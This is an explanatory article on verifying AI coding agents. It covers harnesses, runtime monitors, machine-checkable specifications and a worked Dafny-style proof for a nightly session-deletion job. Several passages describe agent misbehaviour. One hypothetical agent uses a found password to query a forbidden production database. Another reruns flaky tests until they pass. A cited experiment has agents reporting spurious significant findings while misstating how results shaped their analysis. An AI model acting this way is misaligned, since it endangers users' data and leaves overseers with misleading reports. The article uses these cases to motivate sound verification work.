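# Verifying autonomous software-engineering agents that collaborate with humans

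## What a coding agent does and what can be verified about it

A coding agent is a language model that carries out a software task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor and a shell (the program that runs typed commands). A developer describes a change in ordinary language. The agent reads and edits the project's files, runs commands and proposes a change, which people accept, return for revision or reject. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports that coding agents first appeared around 2023 and became widely used in early 2025. It cites an estimate of $34 billion in annualised spending on AI coding applications by September 2026.

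Developers' work now consists less of writing code and more of checking it. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two roundtables of researchers and industrial practitioners, who observed that developers increasingly accept AI-generated code with little scrutiny. The participants considered manual review an unreliable safeguard and expected machine-checkable specifications to become the main basis for trust. These are the opinions of several dozen specialists, not measurements. How far trust can rest on such specifications depends on which claims about an agent a machine can check.

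### An example task

Suppose a developer asks an agent for "a nightly job that deletes expired sessions". A session is the record a web application keeps so that a visitor stays logged in from page to page. The request is realistic because Django, a widely used web framework, does not delete expired sessions automatically, so old records pile up. *Mastering Django* (George, 2016) recommends running Django's clean-up command regularly, for example once a day.

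The repository, meaning the project's code together with its history, has three rules:

- The tests must pass after the last edit and before the agent opens a pull request (a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code).
- A person must approve any change to the database schema, the layout of tables and columns. Even an index that speeds up the nightly query counts.
- The agent must not touch the production database, which holds the real users' data.

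The last rule applies to the agent while it works, not to the job itself, which is meant to delete production records every night once the team merges and deploys it. Nobody can tell from the finished code whether the agent followed the rule.

### The working loop

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) adopts the formula "An agent is a model plus a harness" for its source-code study of eleven such systems. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that people sometimes use "harness" for a whole product. The term is more useful in its narrower sense, the ordinary program around the model that runs its tool calls, stores context and applies permissions.

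*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, the project's own instructions, the working directory and the developer's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns text one token (roughly a word fragment) at a time. The text contains either a message to the developer, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something. For the sessions task, the first call might be a search for files that mention sessions. The harness runs the search, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model's only information about the project comes from this prompt and anything it retained from training.

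The cycle can repeat hundreds of times within one turn. The agent opens the file that defines the session table, proposes a new file with a deletion query, runs the tests, reads an error message, edits the query and runs the tests again. The recorded sequence of these actions and observations is the agent's trajectory. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, writes every message, tool use and result to a local file, and the developer can interrupt or correct the agent at any point.

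When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request and people take over. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that when the hosting service's Copilot agent asks someone to review its change, that person cannot give the required approval, so another reviewer must. By default, a person must also allow the automated workflows to run, because they may have access to secrets. After approval, someone merges the change. The approver is whoever or whatever decides that a proposed action may take effect, and need not be human. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, off by default, that lets administrators count a model's approval towards merging.

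### Ordinary software around a neural network

Nearly everything in this chain is ordinary software: the code that builds the prompt and runs the tools, the editor, the test runner, version control and the merge rules. Engineers can read it, test it and, in principle, prove properties of it. The simplest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined needs only about 100 lines for its loop, while Codex has about 1.1 million lines. Most of the code in the production systems is for safety, user experience and extensibility. The neural network is a single component that takes in text and produces text, but its output determines every next step. Some products use a second network as a check. Claude Code, for example, has a classifier that reviews most actions in its automatic mode.

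How strictly a rule is enforced depends on which side of this boundary it is on. If the team writes "never touch production" into the repository's instruction file, the model receives the rule as more text and usually follows it. If the developer only types the rule into the conversation, it can get lost when the harness compresses a long conversation into a summary, as Anthropic warns can happen to early instructions. A rule in the harness's own code blocks the command whatever text the model produces, but only if the command passes through the harness. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which limits file and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from external servers have to enforce their own limits, so a database tool connected that way could give the agent access to production.

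*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) stresses that a harness update can change which tools the agent has, how it handles context or when its loop stops, even if the model stays the same. A test result therefore applies only to the model and harness version tested.

### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that something fulfils its specified requirements; NIST, the US standards institute, takes this definition from the quality standard ISO 9000. For *validation*, NIST requires evidence that the thing fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. As George points out, if the application in the sessions task keeps its sessions in a cache, the cache deletes stale entries automatically. A deletion job for that application could be pointless and still pass every check against its specification, so verification would not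 reveal the problem.

Assurance is a broader term, which ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a final draft standard on vocabulary, defines as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim in this sense names a property and states under what conditions, for how long, and with how much uncertainty it holds. For example, "In this harness version, no shell command from the agent can open a connection to the production database" comes close to being such a claim, whereas "The agent is safe" does not qualify.

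Evidence for a claim can be formal or empirical. Formal checking proves that a property holds for every permitted input. For the nightly job, the property might be that after a run, every session that had expired when the run began is gone and every other session remains. A program verifier, a tool that proves code meets its specification or reports what it could not prove, would have to establish this for every possible table. Empirical checking runs the program or agent and observes what happens. A test with five records covers only those five, and may reveal nothing about a sixth whose expiry field is empty. Even if an agent completes a hundred independent runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still be almost 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Proofs are also limited, because they depend on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to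 be reliable, such as the verifier and the compiler.

### Why nobody can prove how the network will behave

In principle a neural network is a mathematical function like any other, and there is a field devoted to proving things about such functions. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the problem in its usual form. For a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a property ψ of the output, show that

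∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)).

A verifier searches for a counterexample to a property and proves the property if it establishes that none exists. The standard application is checking that an image classifier gives the same answer for every picture within a small distance ε of a given one.

This scheme fails for language models in several places. A model with vocabulary Σ that accepts up to *n* tokens has on the order of |Σ|ⁿ possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens, and an agent's prompt is much longer than that because it contains whole source files.

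A verifier that looks inside the network can avoid listing inputs, but verifying deep neural networks is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. A draft specification on checking AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes how practical methods give up precision to handle larger networks. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) states that exact solvers are infeasible for deep transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and that token sequences have no tractable counterpart to the small neighbourhood around a picture. Agarwal and colleagues translate a transformer into an automaton that verification tools can analyse, but their construction covers only a single layer.

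Even with more computing power, someone would still have to write down ψ. It may be possible to express "the output contains no command that deletes a table" as a condition on tokens, but nobody knows how to do that for "the output does not mislead the developer."

Weaker guarantees exist. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a property, and extends these to statistical certificates over distributions of prompts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier methods for estimating rare behaviour don't guarantee their accuracy, and proposes one that does. Such guarantees are difficult to apply to an agent because each prompt contains the output of earlier commands, so nobody has a list of the relevant prompts in advance.

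Where possible, it is better to check what the network produces than to check the network itself. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends using a language model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates" for proofs, with a rigorous checker that contains no AI. A wrong candidate then wastes at most time and computing resources. If the checker accepts a proof about the deletion query, it doesn't matter how the model found it. This argument is strong for proofs of a statement that people have already agreed on, but it does not apply to a shell command, which may do damage before the result can be checked.

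### Code, actions and conduct

Verification thus has at least three targets: the code an agent delivers, the actions it takes while producing that code, and its conduct towards the people it works with. Success on one does not establish success on the others. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between technical grounds for trust, such as correctness and security, and human ones, such as whether the system can justify its solution and respond well to feedback. Its list covers little of what happens between request and result, where an agent with shell access can do a lot.

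An agent can write good code and still take a forbidden action. Suppose the agent needs realistic data for its deletion query. It finds the production password in a configuration file, connects to the database and runs the query once. The pull request is flawless, so a reviewer who reads only the changed lines will approve it. The harness can't undo the query either. Claude Code's checkpoints, for example, restore edited files but not remote databases.

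An agent can take only permitted actions and still write bad code. Here, the agent keeps all three repository rules, but its query compares expiry times stored in UTC with the server's local clock. On a server two hours ahead of UTC, the job logs out visitors whose sessions had up to two hours left. The tests passed because they ran on a machine set to UTC. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) combines correctness and safety in the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating a safety property. The paper reviews 38 studies and finds no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks.

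An agent can write good code and take only permitted actions but still mislead people about its work. The experimental evidence for this comes from data analysis rather than software maintenance. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54 and 98 per cent of the time, whereas a valid test would do so about 5 per cent of the time. A script can correctly compute a p-value that would have been valid if the agent had fixed its analysis beforehand. These agents had looked at the data first, and they sometimes relied heavily on the results to choose an analysis while stating that they did not. The prompt encouraged this to some degree. Still, a similar problem could arise in the sessions task if an agent reran an unreliable test until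 it passed and then reported, truthfully, that the tests pass.

Good conduct guarantees nothing about the other two either. An agent may report with complete candour that it has just emptied the wrong table.

The same experiment shows how to measure conduct. Gunsilius and colleagues treat the agent as a random function, Q = A_r(D, Ξ), where *r* is the prompt, *D* the data, Ξ the randomness in the model and its tools, and *Q* the analysis that the agent picks. Unlike a human analyst, the agent can be restarted from scratch any number of times, so they rerun it on subsamples of the data and compute a ratio λ, which is how often the agent picks the same analysis when the result looks favourable divided by how often it picks that analysis overall. A value of 1 means that favourable results do not influence the choice. The method requires a prompt chosen independently of the data and no human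 feedback on intermediate results. This seriously restricts its use for agents that collaborate, because a developer who interrupts and corrects the agent is part of the process and cannot be reset.

### Which properties allow which kind of check

Action limits and rules about order are mostly safety properties, meaning that something bad must never happen, so any violation shows up in a finite part of the trajectory. A runtime monitor is a program that inspects each action and can allow, block or change it. A simple monitor can enforce many of these properties. For the rule on tests, it needs to store only one bit. A passing test run sets the bit, any edit clears it, and the monitor allows a pull request only while the bit is set.

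Information flow is harder to verify because everything the model has read sits in one context, and the harness cannot determine which parts of it influenced a given output. A conservative harness therefore has to treat all later output as secret once the model has read a secret.

| Property type | In the sessions task | Proof | Enforcement during a run | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The job deletes all expired sessions and no others | Yes, relative to a specification, where a program verifier supports the language | Partly: the harness can hold back a pull request until tests or proofs pass | Tests, for whatever nobody has proved |
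| Action limits | No command reaches the production database | Possible for the monitor, not for the model | Yes, on every route the monitor covers | How often the agent attempts a forbidden action |
| Order of actions | Tests pass after the last edit; approval comes before a schema change | Possible for the monitor, not for the model | Yes, with a little stored state | How often the rule stops harmless work |
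| Information flow | Passwords and session records stay out of the pull request | Possible for the harness's tracking rules, not for the model's use of what it has read | Partly, at the price of blocking harmless output | Leaks through channels that the harness does not track |
| Conduct towards people | The agent reports failed attempts and asks when the request is unclear | No | Only fragments, such as attaching the full test log automatically | The only general method: repeated runs, replays and human judgement |

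## Turning a request into a specification that can be checked

A request for "a nightly job that deletes expired sessions" doesn't specify what should happen to a session without an expiry time. Suppose a table holds three sessions at time 15: A expired at 10, B will expire at 20, and C has no expiry time. If a blank means that the session never expires, the job should keep {B, C}. If it means that the application stored the record incorrectly, perhaps the job should keep only {B}. A colleague who knew the application would know which was intended or ask. An agent may pick one without asking, and either version would look reasonable in a pull request. In this example, the developer means {B, C}.

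Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes an "intent gap" between what a person means and what a program does. In his example, a person asks for duplicates to be removed from a list of integers. A typical model writes code that turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], but someone who wanted to drop every repeated number would expect [1, 3, 4]. The gap is as old as programming, but Lahiri argues that agents make it more dangerous, partly because their code looks right whether or not it is. He proposes intent formalization, which means automatically translating an informal request into specifications that a machine can check.

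A written plan alone doesn't make a request checkable. In GitHub's Spec Kit, for example, each phase produces a Markdown document that feeds the next phase. These documents give the agent better instructions, but no tool can run English prose as a test of the code.

### From single examples to whole languages

Lahiri distinguishes four levels of specification. Tests give concrete inputs and expected outputs. Executable contracts are assertions written in the program's own language that run with it. Logical contracts, written in a language such as Dafny or Verus, describe all permitted inputs at once and need a program verifier to check them. A specification in a domain-specific language, a small notation for one kind of problem, is complete enough for a compiler to generate the code from it.

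| Level | In the sessions task | What it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | At time 15, the job turns {A, B, C} into {B, C} | The listed cases only | Someone has to think of the cases that matter |
| Executable contract | An assertion at the end of the job compares the table with a copy from the start | Every run that takes place | Running time, and an alarm only once the error has happened |
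| Logical contract | A postcondition about every possible table | Every permitted input, if the proof succeeds | Specialist notation, and a programming language that a verifier supports |
| Domain-specific language | A retention rule from which a generator produces the deletion query | Everything that the language can express | Building the language and a generator that deserves trust |

An assertion that fails only after a job has deleted data is of little use unless the job runs inside a database transaction that it can still roll back.

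Logical contracts have been slow to write by hand. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to annotate 50 entry-level programs. Models can now draft contracts in minutes, which shifts the work from writing them to checking whether they are right.

Even partial specifications appear to be useful. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by models, in the form of executable assertions, caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of faults from large Java projects. As an example of fuller specification, he describes 3DGen, a system in which several AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a language called 3D. A verified compiler then turns the 3D specifications into parsers, and the system has covered 20 standard network formats. Parsing suits this approach unusually well because the standards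 already describe the formats in detail, while few requests to a coding agent come with such a document.

### A postcondition that an empty table satisfies

A first attempt at a logical contract for the sessions job might be "every remaining session is unexpired". Write *before* and *after* for the contents of the table at the start and end of the job, and let expired(*s*, *now*) mean that session *s* has an expiry time and that this time is no later than *now*. The postcondition is then

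∀s ∈ after: ¬expired(s, now).

The specification accepts {B, C}. It also accepts the empty set, because a statement about every remaining session is true when no sessions remain. A job that wipes the table and logs out every visitor would meet the specification, and a program verifier would correctly prove that it does.

Requiring that every remaining session was also in the table beforehand doesn't help, since the empty set passes that test too. The condition has to work in both directions:

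∀s: s ∈ after ⇔ (s ∈ before ∧ ¬expired(s, now)).

A session is in the table afterwards if and only if it was there before and has not expired. For the three records, only {B, C} satisfies this. The formula also covers two cases that the request left open. A session with a blank expiry time never expires, and one that expires at exactly 15 is removed.

Experts overlook missing requirements in specifications. Lahiri discusses a Dafny specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, but did not require every common element to appear in the result, so an empty result always passed. Marron (2026), in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, describes a similar mistake as common for sorting: the author states that the output must be in order but forgets to state that it must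 contain the same elements as the input. He suggests attaching a single example, such as 3, 1, 2 becoming 1, 2, 3. Logically, the example adds very little, since a program could still return an empty list for every other input. But a model or a human reader can tell from it what the author meant, and it takes almost no effort to write.

It is hard to know when to stop strengthening a specification. Marron develops a contract for a payment function in four versions. The first gives only the types of the inputs. The second requires a positive amount of at most 100 dollars. The third replaces that constant with the user's limit and names the one account the function may use. The fourth allows a larger amount if a log shows that the user approved it. Marron notes that even this version would allow the same payment twice.

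A specification can also be too strict. Visitors keep logging in while the sessions job runs. If session D begins halfway through, it is in the table afterwards but was not there before, so the strong postcondition rejects a job that did nothing wrong. One could restrict the condition to records that existed at the start:

∀s ∈ before: s ∈ after ⇔ ¬expired(s, now).

This version tolerates D, but it also accepts a job that adds made-up sessions, and it still fails if a visitor logs out while the job is running and so removes B from the table. The strong postcondition is right for a function that receives a list of sessions and returns those to keep. For a live table, someone has to specify what other programs may do while the job runs. Lahiri lists side effects and concurrency among the open problems of the field, whose results so far come mostly from self-contained functions.

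### Measuring a specification before any code exists

A specification is sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Usage varies, and *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) swaps the two terms.

Nobody can check either property exhaustively, but Lahiri describes a way to estimate both using a set of tests *T*, each with an input *i* and a correct output *o*. A specification is sound with respect to *T* if it accepts every pair (*i*, *o*). To estimate completeness, the method replaces *o* with an altered output *o′* and counts how often the specification rejects (*i*, *o′*). This requires no implementation, so a team can do it before the agent writes any code.

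For the sessions task, a single test with {A, B, C} as input has eight possible answers, one for each subset, and only {B, C} is right. The weak postcondition accepts the right answer and rejects the four wrong ones that contain A. It also accepts the empty set, {B} and {C}, so its completeness is 4/7, or 57 per cent. The strong postcondition rejects all seven wrong answers. An equally strict specification that treats a blank expiry time as expired accepts only {B}. It is unsound because it rejects the right answer, even though it rejects six of the seven wrong ones.

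Either score is worthless without the other. A specification that accepts everything is perfectly sound, and one that rejects everything is perfectly complete.

The quality of the tests also limits what the scores can show. If the test contains only A and B, the specification that treats blanks as expired gets a perfect score on both measures. Lahiri adds that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and models make, which is harder than altering them at random. Some tasks allow several correct outputs for one input, so an altered output may not be wrong. For this reason, he treats completeness as a fraction rather than a pass or fail.

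Despite these limits, the measures find real errors. They revealed the hole in the common-elements specification. In the same evaluation, the automated check found three specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors.

### Asking the user about the cases that matter

Tests with correct outputs have to come from somewhere, and people are bad at thinking of enough of them in advance. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, present a tool called TiCoder that gets them by asking the user a few simple questions:

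1. A model writes a set of candidate programs for the request, along with a set of candidate tests.
2. The tool runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
3. It ranks the tests by how evenly they divide the programs. If *p* programs pass a test and *f* fail it, the score is min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*).
4. The user sees the top test and answers whether it matches what they want: yes, no or undefined.
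5. After a yes, the tool discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. An answer of "undefined" discards nothing.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat up to a fixed limit. The user then receives the approved tests and the surviving programs.

Suppose a model writes ten versions of the sessions job, of which six keep session C and four delete it. The test "at time 15, {A, B, C} becomes {B, C}" scores 4/6. A test that contains only A scores zero because all ten versions delete A, so the answer would not separate them. When the developer approves the first test, the four versions that fail it are discarded. The developer has also decided, perhaps for the first time, what a blank expiry time means, and the approved test records that decision for later changes.

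If all ten versions delete C, the same test fails on all ten and scores zero, so the ranking gives no priority to a question about C. Questions chosen this way reveal ambiguities on which the model's attempts differ, but they can't be relied on to reveal a misreading that all the attempts share.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the workflow with 15 participants, who each did three small Python tasks. Each task came with five suggested programs, only one of them correct, and participants had to decide which, if any, was correct. With a plain list of suggestions, they were correct 40 per cent of the time. When they first answered two yes-or-no questions, which removed some wrong programs, the figure rose to 84 per cent, a statistically significant difference. They also reported less mental effort and took no longer.

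The effect is large, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose tasks for which the model produced useful tests, and each test was certain to expose at least one wrong program. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 were academics. A study of this size on short functions can't establish how the method would work for a change to thirty files.

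A second variant, in which participants typed the expected output themselves, reached 64 per cent, and its advantage over the plain list was not significant. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Every participant who was shown the list [1, 2, 4, 6] with the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those asked to supply the answer wrote 3. After a wrong reply, the tool throws out every correct program. The researchers doubt that participants would always have noticed the error if the tool had proposed 3 itself.

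A larger experiment replaced the user with a reference program that always answers correctly. On one benchmark, the share of tasks that GPT-4-32k solved at the first attempt rose from 67 to 82 per cent after one question, and to 84 per cent after five. Most of the benefit came from the first question, so developers may not need to answer many. These figures are upper bounds, since real users make mistakes.

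### Recording and approving what the team means

The answers one developer gives an agent in a session do not bind the rest of the team. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype from GitHub's research group and Microsoft Research, adds a formal step in which the team agrees on intent before the agent writes code. The kit reads the existing code, asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask, and presents choices to the team as decision cards. It stores the answers in an *intent artifact*, a plain-language document that links what people meant to the formal specification. Two reviewers must approve the plan.

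The kit then turns the parts of the intent that it can formalise into conditions in Verus, which checks Rust code at compile time. The rest becomes informal specifications, which the kit checks with tests. The tests cover whatever the proof does not, such as a third-party cryptography library. A *trusted boundary* marks where the proof ends, and each result is labelled with the kind of verification that supports it. If the formal specification contradicts itself, the contradiction goes back to the team as a new decision to make.

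For the sessions job, the team could formally verify the rule that selects which records to delete if they wrote it in Rust. But a Django application is in Python, so they would have to move the rule into a separate component or settle for tests. Either way, they would still have to trust the database that deletes the records and the scheduler that starts the job every night.

GitHub Next warns that a model left to write its own specification tends to produce statements that are easy to prove but rule out almost nothing, which it calls "vibe verification". The postcondition that accepts an empty table is an example. The kit's main defence is human approval of the intent, but the kit is also advertised as requiring no background in formal methods. Reviewers who cannot read Verus can approve the English document but cannot tell whether the formula means the same thing. Their approval therefore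 covers the decision about session C but not its translation into Verus.

### How often models translate correctly

Models from 2024 usually made mistakes when translating English descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. A PDDL problem describes a starting situation and a goal, from which a conventional planning program works out the steps. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) converted each model's translation and the correct version into graphs and checked whether they matched, so that different ways of writing the same problem counted as correct. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 per cent were valid PDDL and 94.4 per cent described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. The best model with extra training on the task, Gemma 2 27B, described the right problem in 34.2 per cent of cases.

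Dantas and colleagues use these two figures as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents, although they give most of their main claims the lowest rating for certainty. The range from 24.8 to 34.2 per cent should be read with caution because it comes from two old models on one benchmark with three toy domains, such as stacking blocks. Many of the errors were also fairly harmless, because the models added type declarations that are common in published PDDL but did not belong in these versions of the domains. The gap between 94 and 25 per cent probably does carry over to other models and domains, since a translation can pass every mechanical check for form and still state a different problem.

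Newer figures exist for specifications of code, but they measure different things:

- Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, gave six models 164 short programming problems and asked for specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28 per cent and GPT-5 on 15 per cent. To count as a success, a specification had to accept all correct outputs and none of the altered ones.
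- Dai and colleagues cite an experiment with contracts in ordinary Python, written by GPT-5. Among the contracts that raised no false alarm on the correct program, 39.5 per cent rejected every faulty variant.
- *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on TLA+, a language for describing system designs. With the best of four prompting strategies, 8.6 per cent of runs passed the model checker.

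The figure of 28 per cent understates what the models could express. Yang and colleagues used a model to prove, case by case, that a specification accepts the correct outputs. When they gave the same model specifications written by human experts, it completed the proofs for only 30 per cent of them. A failed proof may mean a bad specification or a weak prover, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Many attempts also failed before the proof stage because they weren't valid Rocq. The TLA+ result has a similar problem, because missing modules and conflicting directories caused the other three prompting strategies to score zero. The Python experiment is more informative about meaning because it required no proofs. Most contracts that accepted correct behaviour in that experiment were too weak to exclude at least one known error.

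Feedback considerably improves the specifications that models write. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote conditions for 110 Dafny programs, trying again whenever the verifier or the tests reported a problem, and solved all but two. In one example, it wrote a postcondition that was too weak in one attempt, too strong in another and correct in a third. The verifier accepted the program with each of them, and only the tests showed which were wrong. The result therefore depended on tests whose expected outputs were already correct.

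Faulty code can also mislead a model that reads it while writing a specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) includes a category for such "misled" specifications. If an agent derives the contract for the sessions job from a query that wrongly deletes C, the contract may require that deletion, and the proof will succeed. According to *Spec-Harness* (2026), existing methods do not even check whether the model has changed the program to fit its specification.

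### Whether a specification can be validated without the user

Lahiri maintains that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source that reliably gives the right answer. Strictly speaking, this is hard to dispute. Dai and colleagues define correctness in terms of sets. A formula stands for the set of input and output pairs it admits, the request stands for the set the user has in mind, and the formula is correct if the two sets are equal. A solver can compare two formulas, but it can't compare a formula with a set that exists only in the user's mind.

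Indirect evidence is still possible. Yan and colleagues propose independently deriving one specification from the request and another from the finished code, then testing whether the two are equivalent. This should catch the misled contract, unless the model misreads the request the same way it did when writing the code.

Shared misreadings are the main difficulty for any method based on agreement. The simplest such method is to have the model write many specifications and take the most frequent one. Dai and colleagues show how this fails on a task to find the largest position at which a list decreases, or return −1 if there is none. Of 30 attempts, eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position exists. Only five were correct, so the method selected the mistaken specification.

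The paper's own method tries to make the model reason in two different ways. It cuts ten draft specifications into fragments and builds two small formal languages from them. A solver chooses the cuts so that every draft can be written in both languages but has a different structure in each. The model then formalises the request separately in each language, and the method accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

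The specifications the method accepted were better than those chosen by voting. On the easier of two benchmarks, those that allowed every correct output rejected 98.6 per cent of faulty programs, compared with 92.8 per cent for the strongest alternative. On the harder benchmark, the figures were 96.2 and 78.3 per cent. The method accepted a specification for only about 30 per cent of the easier tasks and 9 per cent of the harder ones, whereas voting did so for 73 and 49 per cent. Much of this caution is justified, because the drafts contained a correct specification for only 39 per cent of the easier tasks and 13 per cent of the harder ones.

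Depending on the model, between 44 and 69 per cent of the accepted specifications passed all checks for soundness and completeness, so acceptance is still far from a guarantee of either. Using two languages removed only some of the shared mistakes. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 22 per cent of the time across the two languages, compared with 25 per cent within a single language on the easier benchmark. The experiments used small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better on both counts.

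One of their cases supports Lahiri's claim directly. The task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the request doesn't specify what should happen if the word to look for is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one language required the answer "false", while all ten in the other required "true". The request supports both readings. Dai and colleagues conclude that the disagreement can reveal that a choice is needed, but that the user or whoever wrote the requirement has to make it.

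The claim therefore holds for choices that the request leaves open, but not for everything that can go wrong with a specification. A machine can show without help that a specification contradicts itself. Given a few trusted examples, it can also show that a specification accepts an empty table or rejects a correct answer, and automated checks have found such errors after experts missed them. Users also make mistakes, as the participants who answered 3 did. It makes sense to let automated checks remove defective specifications first, and then to ask the user about concrete cases where plausible readings differ.

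The person who typed the request may be the wrong one to ask for clarification. A developer who wants expired sessions deleted may not know why some records lack an expiry time, but whoever wrote the login code might.

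## Proving that the delivered code meets its specification

Suppose the person who wrote the login code confirms that a session without an expiry time never expires. The team can then use a program verifier to prove the strong postcondition for the function that selects which sessions to keep, without running the function.

### How a program verifier works

Verifiers usually work on one function at a time. Besides its postcondition, a function can have a *precondition*, which must hold when the function starts. The verifier assumes the precondition inside the function but must prove it at every call. For example, a faster version of the sessions job could stop at the first unexpired record if the list were sorted by expiry time. Its precondition would be that the list is sorted, and the verifier would reject any call for which it could not prove this.

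The verifier derives *proof obligations* from the code and its conditions. These are logical formulas that, if all true, guarantee that the function meets its specification. For code without loops, the verifier can derive them mechanically by working backwards from the end. If x > 5 must hold after the assignment x := x + 1, then x + 1 > 5 must hold before it. An if-statement produces an obligation for each branch.

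Loops are harder because they can run any number of times. The verifier needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. By induction, it is still true when the loop ends, however many passes there were.

Dafny negates each obligation and passes the result to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make a formula true. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the obligation holds. If it finds some, they are a possible counterexample. The solver can also run out of time, since no method decides all such formulas, so a failed verification does not show that the code is wrong. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that users often have to help by adding assertions, loop invariants and "decreases" clauses, which show that a loop ends. Most developers have never learned to write these annotations.

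With proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. This suits statements that are too hard for an automatic solver, but the proofs get long. The proofs for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself.

### A proof for the sessions job

Let *before* be a list of *n* records, r[0] to r[n−1]. The function goes through them in order and collects those that have not expired:

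```
kept := {}
i := 0
while i < n:
    if not expired(r[i], now):
        add r[i] to kept
    i := i + 1
```

When the loop ends, *kept* must satisfy the postcondition:

∀s: s ∈ kept ⇔ (s ∈ before ∧ ¬expired(s, now)).

A suitable invariant makes the same statement about the part of the list that the loop has already covered:

0 ≤ i ≤ n, and ∀s: s ∈ kept ⇔ (s is among the first i records ∧ ¬expired(s, now)).

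For A, B and C at time 15, *kept* is empty at i = 0 and i = 1, {B} at i = 2 and {B, C} at i = 3. The invariant holds at each of these points. The general proof has four obligations:

1. **The invariant holds at the start.** When i = 0, *kept* is empty and there are no records among "the first 0", so both sides of the equivalence are false for every *s*.
2. **Each pass preserves it.** Assume that it holds for some i < n. If r[i] has expired, *kept* stays the same, and so does the set of unexpired records that the loop has covered. If r[i] has not expired, both sets gain r[i].
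3. **It implies the postcondition at the end.** The loop stops when i ≥ n, and the invariant includes i ≤ n, so i = n. The first n records are the whole list, which turns the invariant into the postcondition.
4. **The loop ends.** The number n − i falls by 1 with each pass, and the loop stops when it reaches 0.

The invariant has to be strong enough for the third step. "Every session in *kept* is unexpired" is also true at the start, and every pass preserves it. But at the end it implies only the weak postcondition, which an empty table satisfies.

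Now suppose the agent misread the request and wrote a loop that keeps a record only if its expiry time is later than *now*. The second obligation fails when the loop reaches C, which has no expiry time. C has not expired, so the right side of the equivalence becomes true, but the code does not add C to *kept*. A solver can find this case even if no test contains a blank expiry time.

### Generating, checking and repairing proofs

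An agent can run a verifier the way it runs a test suite. Suppose the agent's first version of the code contains the bug just described and has no invariant. The verifier reports that the postcondition might not hold. After the agent adds the invariant, the verifier reports that the loop might not maintain it, which points to the faulty condition. The agent corrects the condition, and the third attempt succeeds.

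In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proof scripts one of the best applications for language models, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof they hallucinate. He would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

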